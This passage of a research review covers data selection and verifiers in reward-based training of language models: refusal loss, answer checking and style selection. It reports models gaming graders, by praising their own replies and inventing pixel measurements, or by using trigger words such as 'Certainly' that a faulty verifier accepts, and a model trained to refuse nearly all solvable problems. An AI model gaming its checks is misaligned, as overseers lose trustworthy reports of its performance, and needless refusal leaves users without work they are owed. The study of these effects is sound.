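The method also limits prompts to those that have a pair of replies with a clear winner, which excludes prompts with several equally good replies. The model mostly practises judging finished text, and with only two options it can pick the right letter half the time by guessing. Zhang and colleagues removed questions that the model answered correctly more than 85% of the time but kept those it always got wrong. Constant failure means that the model consistently picks the rejected reply, so some of these questions may have the wrong label.

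### Judges and written criteria

Another remedy is to keep the open-ended task and write down what a good reply should contain. Some developers give a judge model a rubric, a list of criteria for marking each reply. For instruction following, *Vero* uses a program to measure the share of stated requirements that a reply meets, such as a length limit or a required keyword. It also uses Qwen3-32B to score replies to captioning tasks and open questions from 1 to 10 according to written guidelines, sometimes with a reference answer.

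The best run in the table used both methods, but Sarch and colleagues don't report how much each contributed. The programmatic version favours requirements that a program can count, so a model could meet all of them and still write badly. Someone also has to add these requirements to the prompts. For one of the instruction-following sets, Sarch and colleagues added one to ten requirements to each prompt and had a language model reword the result, which makes the requests more demanding and explicit than ordinary ones.

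The judge caused a different problem. In early runs, the model praised its own replies, for example by stating that a description "satisfies all requirements". It also gave exact pixel distances and colour codes that nobody could read reliably from a screenshot. Sarch and colleagues changed the guidelines so that any self-evaluation earned the lowest score, and report that this stopped the model from exploiting the judge. But the judge, Qwen3-32B, reads only text, so it can detect self-praise but can't detect an invented measurement unless the reference answer contradicts it.

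## Training only on answerable problems and the loss of refusals

Verifiability filters also remove questions that have no answer. DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 competition problems for reinforcement learning, is a typical example. Luo, Tan and colleagues gathered the problems from American competitions and two existing datasets, and removed those that a symbolic maths program couldn't grade. Every remaining problem has a reference answer, so the set contains no questions that a model should decline. *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, the documentation for the model trained on the set, reports that a response earned 1 during training if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong or badly formatted.

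*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that models trained on DeepScaleR almost stopped declining unanswerable questions and gave confident, unfounded answers instead. Replacing a tenth of the problems with unanswerable ones taught three of the four models to decline most such questions.

### Why refusing earns nothing

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, an attempt scores p on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never a model's best response under such grading, whatever it believes about the right answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

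The same rule discourages refusals during training. Suppose four of eight attempts at a problem are correct, three are wrong and one is a refusal. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so under GRPO the refusal gets an advantage of −1, the same as a wrong answer. If no attempt is correct, all the rewards are 0 and the refusal isn't penalized. A pass-rate filter discards the problems where all attempts fail most often, and keeps those where a refusal earns less than the average attempt.

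### How SUM makes a problem unanswerable

Shi and colleagues built a dataset called SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math) from DeepScaleR as follows:

1. OpenAI's o3-mini received a problem and five ways to spoil it: delete a necessary condition, make a condition vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something the problem never mentions, or delete the question itself.
2. It chose a suitable change and tried to solve the result. If it succeeded, its instructions were to change the problem again. It could also leave a problem alone if no plausible change existed.
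3. The researchers told the model in training, in every prompt, to write "I don't know." in the answer box if it didn't know the answer.

The table shows one pair, slightly reworded.

| Original problem | Altered problem |
|---|---|
| Take every 1,000-element subset of the whole numbers from 1 to 2015, and pick out its smallest element. The mean of these smallest elements is p/q in lowest terms. What is p + q? | Take every 1,000-element subset of a set of some positive integers, and pick out its smallest element. The mean of these smallest elements is p/q in lowest terms. What is p + q? |

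The original answer is 431. The altered problem has no single answer, because the mean depends on which integers are in the set.

Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 by hand and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's alterations valid. The rate for GPT-4o was only 66.78%, mainly because it often left problems answerable or broke them in obvious ways. Even experts found validity hard to judge, and their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If the sample is representative, about 13% of the training problems labeled unanswerable are mislabeled, and the verifier rewards a model for declining some problems it could solve.

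A response earns a reward of 1 if it correctly answers an answerable problem or refuses an unanswerable one. All other responses, including refusals of answerable problems, earn 0. Shi and colleagues replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training problems with altered ones and kept the other settings the same. They used PPO, which is older than GRPO and compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of a group average.

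In one altered problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, which leaves an average of 35 7/17. The original problem said that the integers start at 1. Without that condition, erasing 37 from the integers 27 to 44 gives this average, but so does erasing 7 from the integers 1 to 69. After ordinary training, the model assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37. The model trained with SUM replied that it didn't know, because many combinations would work.

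### Refusal rates and accuracy

Shi and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and two instruction-tuned ones, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured refusals on 600 unanswerable word problems from UMWP, 1,032 unanswerable factual questions from SelfAware (such as where all aliens live), and 246 human-checked SUM problems.

The models rarely refused unanswerable questions even before training, with average refusal rates between 0 and 0.2. Ordinary training on DeepScaleR lowered these rates further. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on UMWP fell from 0.30 to 0.08. The table compares models after ordinary training with models trained on a set in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable. The first three rows give refusal rates on unanswerable questions, and the others give accuracy on answerable ones.

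| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.00 → 0.04 |
| SelfAware | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.16 → 0.35 |
| SUM | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| GSM8K | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| MATH-500 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.43 → 0.40 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
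| OlympiadBench | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.23 → 0.22 |
| Minerva | 0.24 → 0.22 | 0.23 → 0.19 | 0.17 → 0.19 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| AMC23 | 0.55 → 0.47 | 0.57 → 0.50 | 0.15 → 0.12 | 0.57 → 0.47 |

Accuracy fell in 14 of the 20 comparisons and rose in one, a pattern too consistent to be only noise. Most of the losses are small. The largest are on AMC23, which has only 40 problems, so a drop from 0.55 to 0.47 is about three problems.

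The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost the most on AMC23 and still refused almost none of the unanswerable maths problems. It needed a larger share of unanswerable problems in its training mixture, and at 30% its average refusal rate was about 0.9. For the other models, a 1% share made little difference and 10% was enough for most of the gain in refusals.

### What the mixture teaches a model to refuse

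The mixture raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on UMWP to 0.85, nearly three times its rate before any of this training. This result shows that a model can learn to refuse from a small number of examples, but it doesn't show that the absence of such examples caused the original decline.

A short calculation shows what the reward encourages. Let q be the probability, as far as the model can tell, that a problem is unanswerable, and let p be its chance of solving the problem if it is answerable. Refusing earns q on average and answering earns (1 − q)p, so refusing is better when

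p < q / (1 − q).

A model that can't recognise unanswerable problems would have to use their share of the training set as q. With a 10% share, it should refuse any problem it would solve less than 11% of the time. The cutoff rises to 43% with a 30% share, and with a 50% share the model can't do better than refusing everything. This may be why accuracy tends to fall as the share grows. When the share rose from zero to 50%, average accuracy on the answerable tests fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 for Llama. Both models still answered many problems correctly at 50%, so they had learned at least partly to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones.

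It's unclear how far this skill extends beyond maths. Shi and colleagues take the SelfAware results as evidence that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But they scored only the unanswerable questions from SelfAware, and all five answerable tests are mathematical. A model that refused every factual question would therefore score 1.00 on SelfAware without lowering its other scores in the table.

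The scoring could also miss some good behaviour, because it counts a refusal only if the answer box contains the exact phrase "I don't know." A model that points out a missing condition but puts something else in the box is scored as failing to refuse.

### Whether the problems or the reward made the difference

The loss of refusals could happen even if every reference answer in DeepScaleR were right, so it isn't a correctness effect. It is harder to determine whether it is a selection effect.

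All runs in the SUM experiment use the same reward function and differ only in their problems, but the part of the function that rewards refusals never applies when every problem is answerable. The remedy, adding unanswerable problems, therefore also gives the model a new way to earn a reward, so the experiment is not a clean test of selection.

Relaxing the verifiability filter to admit unanswerable problems would probably do very little without a verifier that recognises justified refusals. With an ordinary verifier, an unanswerable problem has no reference answer to match, so every attempt earns 0 and the model learns nothing from it under GRPO. PPO would behave similarly once its reward estimate reached 0, apart from a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model.

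An experiment that separated the two causes would need at least five runs:

- **Baseline.** All problems are answerable and refusals earn nothing.
- **Reward only.** All problems are answerable, but refusing earns more than a wrong answer.
- **Problems only.** A tenth of the problems are unanswerable, and refusals still earn nothing.
- **Both.** A tenth are unanswerable, and refusing those earns 1.
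- **Random pay.** All problems are answerable, but refusing earns 1 on a random tenth of them and answering those earns 0.

Shi and colleagues ran the first and fourth. The random run rewards refusals as much as the fourth does but gives no information about which problems should be refused. If both runs raised refusals of unanswerable questions equally, the reward would explain the improvement. If only the fourth did, the content of the problems would matter too. Each run would need several seeds, and the tests would have to count refusals of answerable questions, including factual ones.

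### Changing the reward alone

There is some evidence on the reward-only condition. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, where every problem has an answer. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points. An attempt then earns

p − (1 − p)λ

on average, which is above 0 only if λ is less than p/(1 − p). The model started with an accuracy of 70.1%, so the calculation predicts that it should keep answering if the penalty is below about 2.3 and abstain if it is higher.

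With a penalty of about 9, the model ended up answering at most 3% of held-out problems in each of two runs. With a penalty of about 3, it kept answering in the only run, although its starting accuracy suggested it would stop. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute similar exceptions in their other experiments to the model improving fast enough during training to make attempts worthwhile, but they didn't run the control that would confirm this for abstention.

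Changing the reward can therefore turn a model that answers most problems into one that declines nearly all of them, even when the problems stay the same. But a model that abstains on 97% of grade-school maths hasn't learned which questions to decline, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model needs unanswerable examples to learn this.

Kalai and colleagues propose the same kind of penalty for benchmarks, with the rule stated in the prompt. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering is worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is above t. A threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9, and 0.75 gives 3 (their text prints 2, which doesn't match the formula). Stating the threshold lets one model adapt to different penalties without having to guess them.

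### Refusals also fall under supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward for guessing, so a similar loss of refusals after it would suggest that the data is a cause. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports how many factual questions models left unanswered. Each row of the table uses its own question set, so the counts are comparable only within a row.

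| Model size | Instruction-tuned | Fine-tuned on reasoning traces | Trained with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| 32 billion | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |

Tu and colleagues stress that the problem isn't unique to reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the number of unanswered questions about as much. Accuracy on questions that all the 32B models attempted stayed between 17.1% and 17.5%, so the training hadn't added knowledge. Tu and colleagues argue that reports on reinforcement learning should track abstention and calibration as well as accuracy, since some apparent gains come from attempting more questions.

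Selection could be a simple explanation for the loss of refusals. Rejection sampling on answerable problems discards every refusal, because none can match a reference answer. But the fine-tuned models in the table learned from traces by DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning. Those traces may pass on a tendency toward guessing that came from DeepSeek-R1's own reward, so the comparison doesn't completely rule out the reward as a cause.

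In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline on a much wider range of questions. Their benchmark has over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including ones with false premises, missing context or no known answer. A language model judges whether each response abstains, which catches more kinds of refusal than matching an exact phrase. Its judgments agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Two models trained to reason through supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from.

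Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a series of open models with a public checkpoint after each training stage. In most categories, abstention improved during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then declined during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On questions with missing context, however, abstention fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuning data contained too few such questions, and that rewarding definite answers caused the decline during reinforcement learning. They didn't retrain the model to test either explanation.

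The models may still detect when a problem is unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning traces often expressed uncertainty before a definite final answer, and that letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate but no more likely to abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on that information. This would help explain why the instruction-tuned models in the SUM experiment learned to refuse within about 50 training steps, since they may have needed only a reason to report what they could already detect.

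All these measurements come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and even Bottman and Oblomkov used a small model from the Qwen2.5 family. The measurements don't show how often the strongest models of 2026 decline unanswerable questions.

### Paying for useful refusals

Some 2026 methods try to reward refusals without encouraging a model to refuse too much. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives a reward of 0.3 for declining an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what is missing. Suppose again that a tenth of the problems are unanswerable and that refusing an answerable one earns nothing. A model that refuses every problem without identifying what is missing would earn 0.03 on average, compared with 0.1 under the SUM rule. Guessing would therefore earn more than refusing if the model's chance of solving an answerable problem is above about 3%, instead of 11%.

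*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount for "I don't know", so it doesn't need to label questions as unanswerable. If the reward for "I don't know" is 0, a model should answer when it has a better than even chance of being right. Raising that reward makes the model more cautious on every question.

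For models that search for information, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives a larger reward for refusing a question when the model's estimated chance of answering it correctly is lower. The reward for refusing is therefore highest on questions the model never solves, which a pass-rate filter would discard. If some of these questions look impossible only because their reference answers are wrong, the reward would teach the model to decline questions it had been answering correctly.

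## Training with and without answer checking in OpenThoughts

Most developers described so far check answers before training on them. OpenThoughts, a project that builds open datasets for supervised fine-tuning, checked answers at first but later stopped. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) explain the decision in *Open Thoughts*, which draws on more than 1,000 experiments. In most of these experiments, the choice of questions changed a model's scores more than answer checking did.

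### Why OpenThoughts3 dropped the check

An early release, OpenThoughts-114K, has 114,000 questions, mostly in maths and code, with reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1. The team discarded traces with wrong answers, using a language model to judge the maths and test programs to check the code. They didn't check the 4,000 science answers.

Guha and colleagues later trained models of two sizes on this dataset with and without the check. The table shows their average percentage scores across eight benchmarks and by subject.

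| Model size | Training data | Average | Code | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Checked | 41.9 | 21.8 | 62.0 | 41.9 |
| 7 billion | Unchecked | 45.0 | 24.2 | 64.6 | 46.9 |
| 32 billion | Checked | 64.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 63.7 |
| 32 billion | Unchecked | 62.1 | 43.8 | 81.4 | 60.5 |

Checking lowered the smaller model's score by 3.1 points and raised the larger one's by 2.4. Guha and colleagues conclude only that checking may hurt at one size and help at the other, and even this difference could be due to chance. Their error bars reflect variation between repeated tests of the same model, but not between repeated training runs. At three stages of the project, they trained on 31,600 unfiltered questions from the same maths source, apparently with the same recipe, and the average scores were 38.1, 37.6 and 35.2. The largest gaps in the table are also in science, where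 the team hadn't checked any answers.

Other experiments on OpenThoughts-114K also found no benefit from stricter checking. When a program called Math-Verify replaced the language model as judge, it kept only 83,000 examples, and the trained model's score on MATH problems fell from 89.0 to 82.2. The smaller dataset could explain some of that loss. In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote tests for Python answers. A model trained on 16,000 examples filtered by these tests scored 36.0 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 38.5 for a model trained on 16,000 random examples, though the tests may have been faulty.

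Removing proof questions, which the checker couldn't mark reliably, lowered the average score by 2.5 points based on the paper's own numbers, though its caption gives 5.6. Most of the loss was on code benchmarks, and science scores rose, so the drop is only weak evidence that proofs teach mathematical skill.

For OpenThoughts3, the team compared answer filters more carefully. They generated 63,200 answers in each subject, applied a filter, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of the answers that passed. With maths questions, training on answers that a GPT model judged correct gave an average score of 40.0, compared with 41.6 for a random half of the answers. With code questions, the filtered answers gave 40.7 and the random half gave 39.8. Training on all 63,200 unfiltered answers did about as well as the best filter in every subject, so the team decided that filtering wasn't worth the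 lost data.

The final dataset has 1.2 million examples with unchecked answers. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 53% on AIME 2025, compared with 38% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. The traces came from QwQ-32B, which was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 even though it scored lower on several benchmarks.

### Choosing the questions

The next table compares the effects of selection and checking. Each cell shows how many points the average benchmark score changed when Guha and colleagues made the choice on the left for questions in that subject.

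| Choice | Code | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single source instead of the worst | +17.2 | +13.7 | +12.4 |
| Best one or two sources instead of 16 | +4.9 | +3.8 | +2.9 |
| Best question filter instead of random questions | +3.3 | +6.7 | +2.1 |
| Answers that match the majority instead of random answers | +1.5 | −0.6 | −0.8 |

The top three rows overstate the benefit of selection because they show the best of many options, chosen on the same benchmarks. Training noise is up to three points, so some of the smaller gains may not be real. The gaps between sources are too large to be noise. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the answers, so these gaps come from the questions alone. But a poor source may contain broken questions with no right answer, so the gaps aren't purely a selection effect.

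The best question filter depended on the subject. For code, it was to keep the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest. The same filter raised the average score by only 0.3 points for maths and lowered it by 0.3 for science. For both subjects, the best filter was to keep the questions to which GPT-4.1-mini gave the longest answers. This probably also meant more training text per example, as with the hard problems in *DART-Math*.

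Filtering code questions for difficulty raised the model's average score because its maths and science scores improved by almost six points each. Its code score was slightly lower with the filter, at 27.7 compared with 28.6 for random questions.

All these comparisons use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The finished dataset also greatly improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but that result doesn't show whether Llama would have gained more from checked answers.

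### Filters that shrink a dataset

For *OpenMMReasoner*, the multimodal project where difficulty filtering lowered scores, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 103,000 questions and had a large Qwen model write several solutions to each. A rule-based program and a language model both checked the answers, leaving 583,000 solutions. Zhang and colleagues then tried filtering these further before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on them.

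The model averaged 55.2 on three visual maths benchmarks without further filtering. Removing very short solutions lowered the average to 54.2, and filtering by difficulty, measured by how often the sampled solutions were correct, lowered it to 51.3. Every solution had already passed the same check, so wrong answers are an unlikely cause. Zhang and colleagues blame a loss of variety. Dataset size may matter as much, since cutting the number of checked solutions per question from eight to two also lowered the average, to 52.7.

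This is compatible with the gains in OpenThoughts. Guha and colleagues picked the same number of questions each time from a much larger pool, so a better filter didn't leave them with less data, whereas OpenMMReasoner's filters only removed examples.

Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of filtering in *SPARQ*. Gemma-2-27B wrote new problems and reference answers based on the MATH training set. Gemma-2-9B attempted each problem 16 times, and the researchers kept the problems with pass rates from 0.1 to 0.9. Fine-tuning the 9B model on its own accepted solutions raised its MATH score from 38% to as much as 47%.

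Like MetaMathQA, this dataset was tilted toward easy problems, because they contributed more accepted solutions. Havrilla and colleagues tried to correct this by removing 75% of the solutions to problems with pass rates of at least 0.5. This helped very slightly with 100,000 generated problems but hurt with 300,000, where it cut the training set from 500,000 solutions to 350,000. When they held the size fixed at about 33,000, with one solution per problem, sets with an average pass rate near 0.2 beat sets with an average near 0.8 by more than 2.5 points.

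The harder problems were better for training even though more of them had wrong reference answers. Havrilla and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash solve the problems independently, and it disagreed with the reference more often on problems with lower pass rates. The errors may still have hurt training, since hard problems with correct references might have worked better.

Errors probably did more harm when the generator could copy them into new problems. Some versions of *SPARQ* based new problems on the hardest earlier ones, and they did worse than the simple version, which always started from the original MATH problems.

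### Traces that end in a wrong answer

*Shape of Thought* compares wrong-answer traces with right-answer traces and human solutions. The researchers had Gemma-2-27B attempt each problem many times, then fine-tuned smaller models on either the traces with right final answers or those with wrong ones. The table shows the highest test accuracy each model reached. Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, has no human solutions.

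| Task | Model | Human solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH | Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| Python problems | Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Python problems | Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| Python problems | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | – | 16 | 36 |
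| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 21 | 38 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 18 | 34 |

Training on wrong-answer traces beat training on human solutions in all three model families, although on GSM8K and MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained little from any of the data. But right-answer traces from the same generator beat the wrong ones in eight of the ten comparisons, and roughly doubled the score on Countdown, where one bad step usually ruins the solution. The two exceptions are on GSM8K, with gaps of one or two points and only 594 training examples. The wrong-answer set there probably has harder problems, because its traces come from problems that the generator sometimes failed, while the right-answer traces are a random sample.

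The final answer is also a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the trace. The researchers inspected ten wrong-answer traces by Gemma-2-27B and found that six had only minor problems. Of ten right-answer traces, four were fundamentally flawed. One of them counted the ways to choose four courses, including English and at least one of algebra and geometry. Its cases overlapped, but it happened to reach the correct total of 9. An answer checker would accept this trace but reject an otherwise sound one with a slip in the last line.

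*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in models the size of GPT-2, trained on computer-generated school problems. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid traces, although the models were trained only on valid ones.

Models tolerate much less error when the reasoning itself is bad. In another experiment, *Shape of Thought* had Gemma-2-27B write completely flawed traces, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with right-answer traces. Gemma-2-2B's MATH score fell from 23% with no flawed traces to 18% when they made up a quarter of the training data, and to 8% when they made up all of it. It had scored 12% before fine-tuning.

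The paper also cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, who claim in their title that the structure of reasoning demonstrations matters, not the content. An OpenThoughts experiment gives some support to the claim that structure matters. Removing the passages that reconsider earlier steps in a trace cut the average score on four benchmarks from 51.4 to 26.3. But it also shortened the traces from about 11,600 tokens to 330, so the loss of text may explain as much of the drop as the loss of structure. The flawed-trace experiment contradicts the claim that content doesn't matter, at least for Gemma-2-2B.

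### Random errors and random rewards

All of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often errors occur.

Suppose errors strike at random. Let f₊ be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and f₋ the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct attempt then earns 1 − f₋ on average and a wrong one earns f₊. GRPO compares attempts with each other, so what counts is the difference:

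J = 1 − f₋ − f₊.

With 30% false negatives and 10% false positives, J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) is 0.6. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the average update is then 60% as large as with a perfect verifier and in the same direction. Learning should be slower if J is between 0 and 1 and stop if J is zero. If J is negative, training should push the model towards wrong answers.

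Some models come close to this prediction. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions, versus 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is still 0.4. False positives also do more damage than false negatives for the same J.

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. J was therefore zero, yet the model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 when trained with correct rewards. The formula can't explain the gain from random rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

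Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations:

- **Existing habits.** GRPO's limits on the size of each update may strengthen what a model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes reasoning in the style of computer code.
- **Memorised problems.** Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that it couldn't have memorised, only correct rewards produced stable gains.
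- **Model strength.** Another group calculated that the effect of the limits is too small to matter, and found gains in some models outside the Qwen family.

None of these explanations implies that correct rewards are unnecessary. When researchers replaced reference answers with a model's own mistakes, the average score on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. The evidence is narrow, though, because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that train a model with reinforcement learning use a Qwen model.

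### Errors a model can learn to trigger

False positives are most dangerous when the model can cause them. In a study summarised by Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic tasks with deliberately faulty verifiers. Accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct verifier, but fell to 0.6% when the verifier also accepted any response containing the word "python". It reached 64.3% when the verifier instead accepted responses that opened with "Certainly". The damage depended on how much these triggers raised the reward and how often the model initially used them.

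Using a correct verifier every ten steps let stalled runs recover slowly, but preventing a collapse required using it every two steps.

Random errors in the same tasks mostly delayed learning, although an OLMo model ended with lower accuracy when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. False positives that a model can't learn to exploit may also do little harm. In one programming study, weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. But Liu and colleagues got better results on software tasks after strengthening tests known to accept wrong patches.

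Correcting false negatives also raises scores. The TinyV paper examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. TinyV is a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks only rejected answers. It raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer, but Gupta and Joshi note that its own false positive rate is unreported. In the SWE-Gym audit, false negatives followed a pattern, so the rewards also favoured guesses at a project's exact wording.

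Replacing a rule-based answer checker with a language model can introduce false positives. On MATH-500, one study measured 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based checker, compared with 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives for a language model. Those error rates might be acceptable for filtering traces before fine-tuning, but using the language model's verdicts as a reward is riskier.

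### Why copying tolerates more errors than rewards do

A trace with thousands of tokens and one arithmetic slip is still mostly sound material for a model to copy in supervised fine-tuning. Good methods also recur across traces more than any particular slip does, which probably makes them easier to learn. If a checker wrongly rejects a correct trace, the dataset loses a useful example, but the model isn't trained against it.

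Under GRPO, by contrast, a false negative discourages every valid step in the attempt, and a false positive encourages every bad one.

Reinforcement learning can also make an error more common, because the model keeps generating its own training data. Suppose 1% of a model's responses contain a phrase that makes the verifier accept anything, and the model solves 20% of problems without it. The phrase then appears in

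0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) = 4.8%

of accepted responses. A model that copied this dataset perfectly would use the phrase 4.8% of the time, however long it trained. But if the new model then generated fresh answers for another round of filtering and copying, the share would rise to 20%, and after two more rounds it would reach 56% and then 86%. Each round multiplies the odds of seeing the phrase by 1/0.2, or five, as long as the model's ordinary pass rate stays the same.

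Reinforcement learning resembles many small rounds of this process. The calculation also suggests why some triggers fail. If a phrase led to a reward only half the time, each round would multiply its odds by 0.5 divided by the ordinary pass rate, so the phrase would become rarer once the model solved more than half the problems. Egashira and colleagues found that models didn't exploit such a trigger.

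The protection in fine-tuning comes from the fixed dataset. Developers who repeatedly apply rejection sampling to a model's own answers lose much of that protection, even without reinforcement learning.

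## How filters select solution length and style in AliceAI and SWE-Master

A phrase that makes a verifier accept wrong answers spreads through repeated filtering because responses containing it pass more often. Any trait that is more common in accepted answers can spread the same way, even if the verifier never makes a mistake. Examples include a preference for short solutions and reasoning about how to exploit a test. Researchers have mostly measured length and backtracking (reconsidering an earlier step).

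### How checking answers selects a style

Suppose a model writes half its solutions as direct derivations and half as searches with many changes of direction. A verifier that checks only final answers accepts 80% of the derivations and 40% of the searches. Out of 100 solutions, it keeps 40 derivations and 20 searches, so the share of derivations rises from 50% to 67%.

If a model trained on these solutions reproduces the new mix and has the same acceptance rates, each further round of sampling and filtering doubles the odds of style A. Its share rises to 80% after the second round and 89% after the third. The accepted B solutions are just as correct as the A solutions, so the shift comes entirely from selection.

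Collecting more solutions doesn't remove the tilt. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, show this for datasets written by people. They model a writer's bias as rejection sampling. The writer thinks of an example, and if a certain word appears with one of two equally likely labels, discards the example with probability r and thinks of another. Among the kept examples that contain the word, the share with the other label is

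1 / (2 − r).

In the two-style example, B solutions survive half as often as A solutions, so r = 0.5 and the expected share of A solutions among those kept is 1/1.5, or 67%. A larger sample brings the observed share closer to 67% without changing the expected share. The typical error is about 5 percentage points for 100 kept solutions and 0.5 for 10,000.

Gardner and colleagues roughly approximate human bias as rejection sampling. Developers who filter model-written solutions actually perform rejection sampling, so the formula applies more directly to them.

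A style can also have a low acceptance rate because the model uses it on harder problems. Suppose style A solves 90% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, while style B solves 95% and 30%. If 80% of the A solutions are for easy problems and 80% of the B solutions are for hard ones, the verifier accepts 76% of the A solutions and only 43% of the B solutions. The filter then keeps a larger share of the A solutions, although B works better on both kinds of problem.

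### Agreement in place of a reference answer

A verifier normally needs a reference answer, but a developer without one can check a model's solutions against each other. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Yandex's Alice AI Team, 2026) describes how the team did this for MaRS, a set of maths problems and reasoning traces used in the last stage of pretraining an 80-billion-parameter model.

The team extracted about 980 million problems from web pages. Filters for subject, difficulty, question type and wording left 29 million competition-level problems that ask for a computed answer. Most had no reference answer, so the team continued as follows:

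1. A model writes eight independent solutions to each problem.
2. A separate language model extracts the final answer from each solution.
3. The most frequent answer takes the place of the reference. Its share of the eight solutions is the majority score.
4. If the majority score is at least 0.5, the team keeps the solutions that give this answer. Otherwise, it discards the problem.

Together with filters for language, duplicates and programming tasks, this left about one million problems, or 3% of the 29 million.

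The table shows how likely an answer is to reach each of three thresholds the team tested, given the chance that a single solution produces it.

| Chance per solution | 3 of 8 (0.375) | 4 of 8 (0.5) | 6 of 8 (0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.5% | almost 0% |
| 0.3 | 45% | 19% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 64% | 14% |
| 0.7 | 99% | 94% | 55% |
| 0.9 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 96% |

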